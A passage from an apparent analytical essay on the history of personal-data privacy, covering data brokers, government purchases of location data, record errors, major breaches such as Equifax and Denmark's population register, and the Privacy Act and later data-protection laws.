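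Finally, the broker sells the result. The buyer might be a retailer looking for customers near its stores, an investment fund counting visitors to a chain of restaurants, or a government agency looking for a suspect. The woman is unlikely to know that any of them has it.

### How much brokers hold

For the best official study of the industry, the FTC (2014) required nine data brokers to explain their business and found that they had information on nearly every American consumer. One held 700 billion pieces of data, enough for roughly 2,900 on each American adult. Another added more than three billion pieces every month. In 1967 senators had been alarmed to find about three billion records in the whole federal government, although a record on a person usually contains more than one fact.

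According to the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group that analyzed the study, one broker had 3,000 "data segments" for nearly every consumer. Many of these labels were guesses about people's religion, politics, income and health. Brokers also sorted people into groups with names such as "Urban Scramble," which included many low-income Latinos and African Americans. Seven of the nine brokers had shared data with another broker in the study, so someone who found a mistake would have had trouble tracing its source.

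The FTC also gave a hypothetical example of function creep. A broker might label someone a "Biker Enthusiast" so that a store could offer a discount on motorcycles, and an insurer might then treat the label as a sign of risky behavior. Something similar later happened with cars. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that General Motors had collected data on drivers' locations, hard braking and late-night trips without proper consent and sold it to companies that supplied data to insurers. General Motors agreed not to share such data with those companies for five years.

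Newer figures are larger but less reliable. In a case it also finished in January 2025, the FTC cited a sales claim by the broker Gravy Analytics that the company processed more than 17 billion location signals a day from around a billion phones. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, estimated in 2022 that advertising auctions exposed the average American's online activity or location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. Europe's stronger privacy laws may explain some of the gap, but so may the size of the American advertising market.

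### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that investigators had needed a warrant to obtain 127 days of a man's location records from phone companies. But the ruling was about records that the government had compelled a company to hand over, and the justices did not discuss records that a company sells willingly.

Federal agencies have used that opening. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* applied to data it bought. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the FBI confirmed in March 2026 that it was still buying location data. The government argues that officials do not search anyone by buying a product that a marketing firm could also buy. POGO calls this a "loophole" on its campaign page *Tell Congress*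 and wants Congress to close it.

A panel of experts advising the director of national intelligence also raised concerns in a report dated January 2022 and released in June 2023. The panel concluded that the data on sale about nearly everyone included facts that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all. It said the data was available in ways that "far fewer Americans seem to understand, and even fewer of them can avoid" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). It also warned that, even with proper controls, buying the data could increase the government's power to levels that "may exceed our constitutional traditions" (quoted by CBS News).

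The panel also found that the intelligence agencies did not know how much of this data they were collecting, what kinds they had or what they were doing with it, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). The agencies had no common position on what *Carpenter* required.

The intelligence agencies have since adopted rules for buying sensitive data. In a statement about the rules, ODNI (2024) acknowledged that combining scattered records can threaten privacy, as Josephson had observed about dossiers in 1971 and Amodei later described. In September 2026 the agencies published their first report on these purchases, with some figures on spending and on how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argued that the report had widened the gap in transparency between the intelligence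 agencies and federal law enforcement, and that Congress should require agencies such as the FBI to disclose what they buy.

The House passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. So in 2026 the protection for records of a person's movements depended largely on how an agency got them. An agency generally needed a warrant to demand the records from a phone company, but it could often buy similar records, collected by a weather app, from a broker without a warrant.

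The extent of the harm is less clear. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that it had approved only five searches of Americans' location data in two and a half years. But in 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies had used bought location data without following its privacy rules. Harm from these purchases is also hard to detect, because the people in the data get no notice and so have little chance to complain.

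### Did fear of the state leave companies free?

The media scholar Jennifer Holt thinks the critics of the 1960s helped create this situation. In *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Holt calls the defeat of the data center "a pyrrhic victory." Holt argues that Congress was so worried about a central government data store that it overlooked the danger of leaving data to companies, which "filled the vacuum." Holt does not argue that government control would have been better. The paper also quotes the historian Margaret O'Mara, who says that lawmakers asked for openness about data when they could have limited its collection, and that they regulated the government but not private industry.

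The Privacy Act of 1974 is good evidence for Holt, since it covered federal agencies but not employers, banks, insurers and marketers. But Congress chose to leave them out. The HEW committee had recommended rules for both private and public systems, and the Senate's bill covered companies until senators narrowed it and left the question to a study commission. Igo writes that the commission's deliberations on extending the act "went nowhere."

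The Fair Credit Reporting Act is harder to fit into Holt's account. Congress regulated the largest private data banks four years before it regulated federal agencies, and Gallagher had helped investigate those data banks. Holt credits Senator Edward Long with an ignored warning that the data center could become "a form of Frankenstein monster" if its planners neglected "individual, private interests." In context, Long seems to have meant the interests of private individuals. His 1967 book on privacy, subtitled *The Invasion of Privacy by Government and Industry*, is better evidence that he worried about companies.

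The idea that companies filled a vacuum left by the rejected data center also has problems. The center would have held records that agencies already had. Internet companies made their money from data on searches, friendships and movements, which the government had never collected on that scale. Opening the center in 1967 would not have stopped anyone from selling advertising 30 years later.

Congress probably made a more important decision later, when it did not pass the online privacy law that the FTC requested in 2000. Internet advertising was about a thirtieth of its 2024 size when the FTC made the request. By then the dispute over the data center was more than 30 years old, and lawmakers had newer reasons for leaving the industry alone, including the hope that it would regulate itself.

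O'Mara's point about limiting collection is stronger, because it applies even where Congress did regulate business. The Cato Institute, which is usually skeptical of regulation, argues that the 1970 credit law gave consumers little or no privacy or control while blocking some of the lawsuits they could have brought without it. If Congress had extended similar rules to every company in 1974, advertisers might have complied by publishing notices and collecting signatures. The 1970 law could still cover more than it does. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many data brokers as credit bureaus, but it withdrew the plan five months later.

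### Did people accept the exchange?

One counterargument is that people gained more than they lost from this data collection. Credit files let a bank lend to a stranger within minutes. According to the FTC, Howard Beales, one of its officials, told senators that the modernization of credit reporting had played "a key role" in giving Americans rapid access to credit. In a 2014 study, the FTC also recognized that data brokers help companies detect fraud and help shoppers find products they want.

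People also value the free services highly. In 2019 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published surveys in which Americans said how much money they would want for giving up various services for a year. The median answer was about $17,500 for search engines and about $320 for social media. Hypothetical answers are imprecise, but these suggest that people would miss the services badly. The surveys did not measure whether people agreed to what happens to their data.

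In 1973 the HEW committee saw nothing inherently unfair in giving up some privacy for a benefit, so long as both sides helped set the terms. That is a reasonable test, and modern privacy policies do poorly on it. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American would need roughly 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of Americans said they frequently agreed to such policies without reading them, and 67 percent said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data.

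People may know that they are missing the details and still think it worthwhile to trade their data for benefits. Joseph Turow and colleagues tested that explanation in a 2015 survey. They found that 58 percent of Americans wanted control over what marketers learned about them but had come to accept that they had little, an attitude closer to resignation than to consent.

Apple provided a larger test in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Estimates vary, but most people seem to have refused. Meta, which owns Facebook, expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. People could refuse for free and keep using the app, so the result shows that many did not want to be tracked, but not how many would have paid to avoid it.

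Paying for a service does not always protect a customer's privacy, either. AT&T and Verizon sold access to the locations of customers who paid them every month. The Federal Communications Commission fined them, and the Supreme Court sided with the commission 8–1 in June 2026, according to Techdirt.

Josephson had seen part of the problem in 1971. If the law protects only the privacy people expect, a company can reduce their rights simply by announcing what it plans to do. People were already signing forms that allowed extensive investigation of their lives to get loans or insurance. Josephson also considered the hopeful view that people would adapt to exposure and stop minding it, but replied that people can also get used to a polluted stream.

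### The verdict on commercial dossiers

Brenton and Packard were right that companies were building files on ordinary people. The credit bureaus, insurers and marketers they named went on to collect far more. Brenton and Packard did not predict that advertising would pay for most of this collection, but their warning did not depend on how companies would make money. Miller was right about networks in the home, though early, since few households went online until the 1990s.

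Critics who expected a federal data center to expose people's private lives get the verdict *right harm, wrong actor*. Companies assembled the broadest records of what Americans buy, read and do, without a central government computer. But these critics were not entirely wrong about the government, which now buys data from these companies. Gallagher deserves a better verdict than most of them because his 1968 warning about linked files included credit bureaus.

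## Errors, leaks and decisions made from records

A file can harm people even when nobody wants to watch or control them. For example, a court may never tell the police that it dismissed a case, or a thief may copy the whole file. Gallagher described such dangers to a conference of computer specialists in Atlantic City in April 1967. Kraus cites that speech as the source of five threats: wrong data, technical faults, misuse by staff, misuse from a distance and broken confidentiality rules. The data center Gallagher had in mind never opened, but all five happened to other files that agencies and companies kept.

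### Wrong data in criminal and credit records

Errors spread easily when one organization distributes records that others supply. The FBI's National Crime Information Center, which began sharing police records nationwide by computer in 1967, works this way. The HEW committee explained in *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping* that the center could do little if a police department sent in a partly wrong record or never reported how an arrest ended.

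For *Data quality and due process in large interorganizational record systems* (1986), Kenneth Laudon, a professor at New York University, compared random samples of the criminal histories that the FBI sent out with local court records. In the FBI's computerized file, 54 percent of the histories were incomplete, inaccurate or ambiguous in some significant way. Laudon also found that about 11 percent of the warrants in the file of wanted people were no longer valid, so police could arrest someone on a warrant that a court had already withdrawn.

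In 2006 the attorney general told Congress that about half of the FBI's arrest records still did not show how the case had ended. eWeek's *Which Is Scarier* describes a review that put the rate of missed records and false matches in FBI searches at 11.7 percent. An association of background screeners, who sell a competing service, commissioned that review. Private background checks may be no more accurate. In 2024 the criminologists Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared private checks on 101 people in New Jersey with the state's records. At least half of the people had a charge on their private report that did not match the state's records.

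In the best study of credit report errors, from 2012, the FTC helped 1,001 people go through 2,968 reports from the three national credit bureaus and dispute anything that looked wrong. About 26 percent found an error that could matter to a lender, and 21 percent got a bureau to change something. Corrections moved 5 percent into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. If the sample was typical of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files, about 10 million people had errors that serious.

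An industry-funded study in 2011 had found such errors in only about half a percent of reports. It counted reports while the FTC counted people, most of whom had three reports, but that explains only part of the gap. In 2024, Consumer Reports asked over 4,000 volunteers to check their reports, and 27 percent reported a serious mistake. This evidence is weaker because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, and nobody confirmed the mistakes they reported.

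### From an arrest to a lost job

In 1981 police in Philadelphia arrested Evelyn Houser after she tried to cash a check she had found. She completed a program for first offenders and was not convicted. In 2010, aged 69, she applied for a temporary job at the Census Bureau, where she had worked in 1990, but she did not get it. The bureau checked applicants' names against FBI files. Its standard letter gave people with an arrest record 30 days to send official court documents, even if the arrest had not led to a conviction.

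Each step in this chain adds a possible error:

1. The police record the arrest and send it to state and federal files. This record is often accurate.
2. A prosecutor drops the case, or a court ends it without a conviction. Someone has to report this separately, and often nobody does. This is where the most damaging omission usually enters.
3. An employer searches the file and sees an arrest with no outcome.
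4. The employer asks the applicant for proof, which may be decades old or no longer exist.

Correcting a record later may not help. In 1973 some states already required arrest checks on people who wanted to work as physicians, barbers or plumbers. The HEW committee pointed out that once the FBI's center had released a record, the center could not make sure that everyone who had seen it would learn the outcome of the arrest. To do that, it would have had to track everyone who received the record, directly or secondhand.

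A 1962 experiment shows how much it can matter when an arrest record omits the outcome of the case. The sociologists Richard Schwartz and Jerome Skolnick showed employers a file on a man looking for unskilled work. When the file mentioned no arrest, 36 percent were interested in hiring him. When it said that a court had acquitted him of assault, only 12 percent were, but a letter from the judge confirming the acquittal raised the figure to 24 percent. Each group had just 25 employers, so the percentages are rough. Computers later brought old arrests to the attention of many more employers, but the prejudice already existed when such files were on paper.

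Houser and other applicants sued, arguing that the Census Bureau's procedure discriminated against Black and Latino people, whom the police arrest at higher rates. The government settled for $15 million in 2016.

### Were paper files any better?

Laudon's results support people who blamed the record keepers more than the computer. He also sampled the FBI's older file, which was still largely manual, and found significant problems in 74 percent of its histories, compared with 54 percent in the computerized file. Computerization may not explain the whole difference, since only some states contributed to the newer file and those states probably kept better records.

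Computers also make some errors easier to find. A program can list every arrest more than a year old with no outcome, while a clerk with a card file would have to read every card. In the FTC's study, 262 people disputed something in their reports and 206 of them got a change. In the 1960s, an applicant often could not see the gossip an investigator had collected for an insurer.

But being able to find an error does not give anyone a reason to fix it. A police department that reports how an old case ended does extra work, and most of the benefit goes to the person it arrested. This helps explain why half the FBI's arrest records still lacked outcomes in 2006, long after the technical obstacles had become manageable.

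### When the computer is wrong

Gallagher's second threat was that a machine fault could distort correct information. The breakdown of the French family allowance system was an early example. Everyone could see that it had failed, but a fault can do more damage when the machine's output looks normal.

From 1999, the British Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Bugs made money appear to be missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and branch managers could not see enough of the system to provide that evidence. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 of them in cases that relied on Horizon, and many went to prison or lost their homes. A judge confirmed in 2019 that the software had been unreliable, and Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024. A public inquiry reported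 in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

Faulty rules can do similar harm in software that works as intended. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer decide that people had committed fraud when their records did not match their employers'. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits. The state later reviewed 22,427 decisions that the computer had made alone and found that 93 percent were wrong.

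### Misuse by staff and by the organization itself

The HEW committee thought most leaks came from employees who took bribes or did favors for friends. It described the problem as how to prevent "authorized" access for "unauthorized" purposes. Access controls don't help much with this problem, because these employees need access to the records to do their jobs.

Disciplinary records that the Associated Press requested from states and large police departments give a rough measure of how often employees misuse police databases. The AP reported in 2016 that, over three years, officers and other employees had lost their jobs, resigned or served suspensions more than 325 times for such misuse. Some had looked up former partners, neighbors or journalists. The true number of cases must be higher, since many departments did not keep or release these records. A single person can also take many records.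 Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, copied tax records and gave journalists information about Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. He received a five-year prison sentence in 2024, and the IRS later said the theft had affected more than 400,000 taxpayers, including businesses.

Confidentiality rules can also fail when the organization itself decides to release records, as when the IRS gave addresses to immigration authorities in 2025.

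The data center's planners relied on the Census Bureau's reputation, but the bureau's record was worse than they knew or admitted. The researchers Margo Anderson and William Seltzer showed in 2007 that the bureau had given the Secret Service information on 79 people of Japanese descent in the Washington area in 1943. A wartime law had suspended the confidentiality rule, so the bureau probably acted legally, but people had answered the census on the understanding that their answers would remain secret.

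### Break-ins from a distance

Willis Ware, who later chaired the HEW committee, described the fourth threat in the same month as Gallagher's speech. *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) listed weaknesses in a shared computer's staff, hardware, software and especially communications. Ware also asked whether a foreign intelligence service might target a computer network.

Early intruders were less of a threat. EDP Analyzer (1979) described how a 15-year-old in California connected to a university computer with $60 worth of second-hand equipment. Intruders could take far more once organizations put large files on networks. In September 2026, thieves took 8.8 million records from Denmark's population register in ten days. Someone copying one paper record a minute during office hours would need about 70 years to copy that many.

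The largest breach of 2026 by official count was at Canvas, a system that schools use to manage courses. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) puts it at 275 million users, based on a notice in Wisconsin. The group warns that its figures measure exposures of information, not unique people. Health companies also had large breaches that year. The breach at the dental insurer DentaQuest affected 15 million people, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *DentaQuest Breach Affects 15 Million in Largest US Health Data Breach*. The count for Oracle Health later reached nearly 20 million, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*.

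| Breach | People affected | Harm traced to it in public |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | About 22 million, including 5.6 million whose fingerprints the thieves took | The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from Beijing; no confirmed identity theft |
| Equifax, a credit bureau, 2017 | About 147 million | A settlement of at least $575 million; no confirmed pattern of fraud |
| Canvas, 2026 | 275 million users | None established |
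| Danish population register, 2026 | 8.8 million, including people who had died or moved abroad | None established |

American officials attributed the first two thefts to China, which would answer Ware's question. Spying explains the lack of visible victims in both cases better than fraud does, because a spy agency has no reason to open credit cards in people's names.

Harm is also very hard to trace to one breach. A government survey found that about 24 million Americans were victims of identity theft in 2021, but many people's details have leaked several times, and a victim can seldom tell which leak the thief used. In 2018 federal prosecutors linked a loan fraud in Virginia to the personnel office's files, then acknowledged that they did not know where the criminals had obtained the data. So the breaches may have caused harm that no one has traced, but that doesn't justify treating every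 stolen record as an injury.

In November 2026 the FBI was reportedly investigating a break-in at its National Crime Information Center (Greig, 2026, *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*). Sabin wrote that the break-in could affect anyone who had been arrested or reported missing (2026, *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*). If so, the record of an old arrest that never led to a conviction could now reach people with no legal right to see it.

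### What Baran asked for in 1966

Paul Baran gave Gallagher's subcommittee seven safeguards, which appear in *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)*. He wanted operators to:

- encrypt communication lines that carried sensitive data, which means scrambling the data so that an eavesdropper cannot read it;
- never store files in fully readable form;
- have outsiders make random checks of programs for a "secret door";
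- agree on rules for queries between systems before connecting them widely;
- detect unusual requests and "flag the request to a human operator";
- verify and record where each request came from;
- audit the requests and report suspected misuse to the authorities.

Baran wanted enough encryption to make eavesdropping more trouble than it was worth, but he did not ask for unbreakable codes. The table compares four of his proposals with what happened in the three breaches whose methods are best known.

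| Safeguard | Personnel office | Equifax | Danish register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt lines | Would not have helped, since the thieves used a stolen login | The thieves hid their activity inside encrypted connections | Would not have helped, since they used a company's legal connection |
| Encrypt stored files | Missing for important files | Missing for passwords that opened more databases | Would not have stopped lookups through an approved account |
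| Limit queries between systems | A contractor's login gave access to the agency's network | One website led to 48 unrelated databases | A rule existed, but the register did not enforce it |
| Flag unusual requests | Staff missed the intruders for almost a year | A monitoring device was not working properly | No effective alarm |

Encrypting communication lines, the first item on Baran's list, is now standard on the web, but it would not have prevented any of these thefts. A Homeland Security official told Congress that even encrypting the stored files would not have helped the personnel office, because the system would have decrypted them for anyone with a valid login.

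The thieves entered Equifax's systems through the website where people disputed errors in their credit files. The company had not installed a security update that had been available for two months. The thieves ran about 9,000 queries over 76 days. A device meant to inspect encrypted traffic could not do so because its security certificate had expired. When staff renewed the certificate, they noticed the suspicious traffic almost immediately.

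The most important safeguard missing in Denmark was Baran's alarm for unusual requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘A deeply serious incident’*, reports that intruders used a small company's account to make well over 14 million lookup attempts, or about 16 a second for ten days. The company was allowed to look up only people it had already identified, but the register kept answering, and officials noticed only when they prepared the company's bill. They had recorded the requests, as Baran had advised, but used the records for billing, not as an alarm. The minister responsible agreed that warning lights should have come on, according to B.T.'s *Misbrug af CPR-adgang stod på i ti dage* (2026).

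Denmark then began monitoring lookups. In November the monitoring stopped a second incident after intruders had reached the details of 11,000 people, as Jyllands-Posten's *Endnu et CPR-læk med 11.000 personer er blevet opdaget* (2026) reports. The September intruders had reached 800 times as many. Nobody knows whether the second group would have taken as much as the first, but this is unusually direct evidence that the kind of alarm Baran described in 1966 works.

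Denmark had also had a warning about unencrypted files in 2015, when a delivery error sent two discs with data on more than five million people to a Chinese visa office in Copenhagen, according to Martin (2026), in *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people*. The authorities found no evidence that anyone had copied the discs.

### Why the plain warnings held up better

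Gallagher's list and Baran's safeguards have held up better than the images of total control, partly because the harms they addressed required fewer things to happen. Wrong records can hurt people whenever an organization keeps a large file and makes decisions from it. A computer-supported police state also requires officials who want one, and courts, voters and journalists who fail to stop them.

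Some of the plain warnings described things that were already happening. An Ohio newspaper editorial, reprinted in Gizmodo's *This 1966 Article About ‘Computer Danger’ Predicted a Bleak Future*, reported that private investigators were already getting confidential tax information, and that an employee had used a company's computer to steal thousands of dollars' worth of services. It also predicted that central data banks would replace most written records within "a few years" and reveal anyone's secrets at the push of a button. But federal record systems were still largely on paper eight years later.

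This makes the plain warnings less impressive as forecasts. Almost anyone could have predicted that a file on millions of people would contain mistakes, and Gallagher did not estimate how many. Baran had more insight because he named specific defenses, and later breaches showed which ones mattered. He also understood how fast the machines were changing, and told the subcommittee that future computers might be 10,000 times as powerful.

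The specialists made some mistakes despite their technical knowledge. The HEW committee expected insiders to remain the main problem and thought technical barriers could make almost any computer installation safer than paper files. It did not foresee outsiders in another country copying files on millions of people. But its phrase about authorized access fits the Danish breach exactly, because the register treated the thieves as an approved customer.

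Gallagher was *right* about inaccurate data, malfunctions, dishonest staff and broken confidentiality rules. He was *early* about remote access, since thefts on a national scale came only after organizations had connected their files to the internet. The evidence of serious harm is strongest for inaccurate records and faulty software, where people can point to a lost job or a false conviction, and weakest for the giant breaches, which get far more attention.

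## The laws that followed, and whether they averted harm

Gallagher and his allies wanted new laws, and between 1970 and 1988 legislatures in several countries passed them. This makes the warnings harder to judge, because a warning that leads people to prevent a harm will later look like a false alarm. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it is about, and people may respond in ways that make it false.

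### How to recognize an averted harm

The absence of harm after a law passed is weak evidence about whether the warning was right. Suppose the law prevents the harm nine times out of ten. The chance of seeing no harm is then 90 percent if the harm would otherwise have occurred and 100 percent if it would not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the absence of harm only slightly favors the view that it was never coming.

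Other evidence can separate them. The best evidence is a plan that officials had started to carry out and then dropped because of the warning. Comparing places that acted with places that did not also helps, as does checking whether the harm appeared in gaps the law left or returned when people stopped following it.

The ozone case passes these tests well, because the harm had started and its cause shrank after people acted. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the amount of chlorine from them in the air later began to fall.

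It is less clear how much harm was averted by correcting the year 2000 computer problem. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion correcting programs that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong. But little went wrong in Italy or South Korea either, and they had prepared much less. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, although the comparison is imperfect because those countries benefited from software that others had corrected.

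### The principles of 1973 and the act of 1974

The committee that advised HEW proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice for all computerized systems of records about people, in business as well as government. Violators would face criminal penalties, lawsuits and court orders to stop. Congress turned the code's five principles into the Privacy Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on December 31, 1974. The act covered both paper and computerized records, but only those held by federal agencies.

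| Principle of 1973 | What the Privacy Act requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No secret record systems | Agencies publish a notice describing each system | Covers only records that staff look up by name or another identifier |
| People can find out what a record contains and how an organization uses it | People can see and copy their records | Police and intelligence agencies can exempt many systems |
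| No new use without consent | Agencies need written consent to disclose a record | Twelve exceptions, including "routine use" |
| People can correct their records | People can ask for a correction and sue if an agency refuses | The same exemptions for police and intelligence |
| Data must be reliable and protected from misuse | Agencies must keep records accurate and secure | Victims have trouble winning damages |

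The act also barred agencies from keeping records of how people exercise First Amendment rights such as speech and protest. Congress plainly had files like the Army's in mind, but it made an exception for law enforcement.

The third principle mattered most for linking files. The committee thought that improper linking would pose little danger once strong safeguards existed, and that until then there was a good case for discouraging linking. The principle protects accuracy as well as secrecy, because data that is good enough for one program may be out of date for another, as Social Security's citizenship data was for SAVE.

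But the law weakened this principle more than the others. The committee had wanted people to be able to prevent a new use of their information. In 1977 a study commission restated the ideas behind the act as eight principles. These called only for "limits" on how organizations use and disclose information, so an agency could comply without asking anyone's permission.

### Exceptions, remedies and the missing regulator

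Agencies used the routine use exception to share records for Project Match in 1977. The exception only requires an agency to announce a compatible use in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. EPIC argues that Congress meant the exception to be narrow and that agencies have stretched it. It says the same of a second exception, which lets an agency's employees see records they need for their work and which DOGE relied on in 2025.

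In *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which the act had created, identified another large gap in the act's coverage. The act applied only to records that an agency actually looked up by a name, number or similar identifier. A computer could just as easily search by characteristics. The commission gave the example of listing all blonde women who were executive directors of federal commissions. A file that officials searched only in this way fell outside the act, even if it named everyone in it.

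The remedies were weaker than senators had wanted. The bill that the Senate Committee on Government Operations approved would have let the attorney general or any injured person ask a court to stop a violation. Under the final act, courts can order an agency to show people their records or correct them, but for most other violations they can only award money, and only if the agency acted intentionally or willfully. People who want a court to stop an agency from sharing their records have to rely on other laws.

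Two Supreme Court rulings made it harder to win money under the Privacy Act. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the government had revealed a coal miner's Social Security number in a disability case, and the Court held that victims could collect the act's $1,000 minimum only if they proved actual damages. *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) grew out of computer matching. Investigators compared pilots' licenses with Social Security disability records and found Stanmore Cooper, who had not told the aviation authorities that he had HIV. A trial judge found that the agencies had broken the act, but the Supreme Court ruled that emotional distress did not count as actual damages, although distress is the usual result of exposing a medical secret.

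The Privacy Act can still be expensive for the government when a leak ends someone's career. In 2008 the Justice Department agreed to pay about $5.8 million to settle with Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom officials had wrongly linked to the 2001 anthrax attacks. Most people whose records an agency shares improperly cannot show such a large loss.

The Senate bill would also have created a permanent privacy commission. Congress replaced it with the temporary study commission and left the Office of Management and Budget to guide the agencies. The study commission called the act "a large step forward" but found that agencies had used the act's flexibility to work against its spirit. It wanted an independent body to decide questions that an agency should not settle alone, such as whether a record system should exist. The commission's recommendations never became law, according to the Congressional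 Research Service (2004).

The commission advised against extending the act to companies. It thought that regulating every private file would give the government an unprecedented role in controlling information, which was a reasonable concern. It also thought that customers who understood a company's practices could protect themselves by choosing among competitors. That argument depended on customers being able to see what companies did, and the later growth of data brokers showed that they could see little of it.

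The act's opponents had made predictions too. In 1974 the budget office expected the law to cost $200 million to $300 million a year, plus $100 million to set up. In 1977 it estimated that setup had cost about $29 million and the first year about $37 million. Agencies had also feared a flood of requests and fights over medical records, but neither happened. The cost may have been low partly because the act required little.

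### What the 1988 law added

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 regulated the comparison of whole files. Agencies had to sign a written agreement stating the purpose, legal basis and expected savings of a match, and a data integrity board inside each agency had to approve it. Before cutting someone's benefits, officials had to verify the result independently and give the person notice and a chance to object. Congress added that the law did not authorize "a national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals."

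The right to notice reached people fairly quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked three welfare programs. Its *Computer Matching Act* (1991) reports that more than half the states were following the notice and verification rules by June 1990, though they thought the rules costly. Michigan's automated fraud decisions later showed that such rules address a real danger.

The boards did less. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) covered 71 matching programs at 14 agencies and examined 277 of their 447 agreements in depth. It concluded in its subtitle that the quality of decisions and supporting analyses was "little affected" by the law. *Computer-Matching* (Clarke and Dixon, 1994) was harsher, with a headline stating that agencies had largely ignored the controls.

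But counting approved agreements misses the matches that officials never proposed. Inspectors general investigate fraud inside agencies, and in a later GAO review, their staff at four agencies said the slow approval process had discouraged them from matching. In 2016 Congress exempted inspectors general from the law. So the law did discourage some matching, but probably because complying was a nuisance, which would discourage useful matches as well as harmful ones.

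### Do the rules bind a government that resists them?

The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 are a hard test of these laws, because the government wanted to share data and had lawyers to defend it. The ruling on federal personnel records came 21 months after DOGE got access. By then, as Trujillo notes, many of its staff had left the government and the office had withdrawn their access. The legal question does not seem to have been difficult, since the judge wrote that the government's lawyers "barely defend" what happened (Rogelberg, 2026, *Judge*).

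Courts also required proof of harm before stepping in early. In April 2026 an appeals court lifted limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data because the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) reports that the government had conceded three months earlier that DOGE associates might have improperly accessed data there. People whose data an agency has shared seldom know what happened to it, so they will often fail such a test. A proposed class action over federal employees' data was still proceeding in August 2026, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

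Even the right to correct a record proved unreliable. In the SAVE lawsuit, a naturalized citizen in Virginia swore that Social Security still listed them as a noncitizen and that they had tried and failed to correct this before the November 2025 elections (*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

The SAVE case exposed a more basic weakness in the Privacy Act's protections, which is that a later Congress can undo them, perhaps without meaning to. In a preliminary ruling, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court let the system continue because it found that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the Privacy Act. The 1996 law says that, "notwithstanding" any other law, no agency or official may restrict the exchange of citizenship information with the immigration authorities. Justice Ketanji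 Brown Jackson objected that when a statute forbids disclosure, the restriction comes from the statute and not from an official, but the majority called that distinction "illusory."

Consolidation sped up in 2025 after the president's instructions changed, though the main text of the Privacy Act was the same as in 2024. This is evidence that something had been holding agencies back, but also that much of the restraint came from officials' willingness to follow the rules.

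### France stopped a plan and New Zealand built one

France has the clearest case of an averted harm. In 1970 its national statistics institute described a project to computerize the national register of individuals. The project became SAFARI, which would have used each person's identification number to link files across the government. On March 21, 1974, the journalist Philippe Boucher revealed it in Le Monde. Critics compared it to the files of the wartime Vichy regime. Within weeks, the prime minister had restricted new links between ministries' computers. A commission then drafted a data protection law, which Parliament passed in 1978, creating a regulator, the CNIL.

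SAFARI was a named system, and officials were working on it when the decision was made to stop. But the newspaper and the public reaction brought about that decision four years before the law existed, so the law can be credited only with later results, which are mixed. Parliament let the tax authorities use the identification number from 1999. In 2016 the government created a database of photographs and fingerprints for up to 60 million holders of passports and identity cards, and the CNIL could criticize it but not veto it.

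The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, while it was building large government computer centers. It appointed a commissioner to supervise public files and did not try to stop the use of computers. A committee of the West German parliament rejected a universal identification number in 1976. Germany passed a law in 2021 to use the tax number as a universal identifier across government registers, so any harm from such a number was delayed by 45 years.

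Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, after protests over its 1970 census. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerized file on people needed a license from a new Data Inspection Board. Sweden kept its existing personal numbers and population registers.

New Zealand went ahead with the kind of central police computer that critics elsewhere feared. The system at Wanganui, which opened in 1976, held criminal convictions and car and gun licenses for the police, the transport authority and the justice department. Many protesters called it Big Brother, and one of them, Neil Roberts, died in 1982 when he set off a bomb at the entrance. The system ran until 2005 and New Zealand remained a free country, which is evidence against the idea that such a computer leads to tyranny. But New Zealand had passed a law that created a privacy commissioner for the system and let people ask for their records,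 so its experience does not show what happens when a government ignores the warnings completely.

### The Nordic registers

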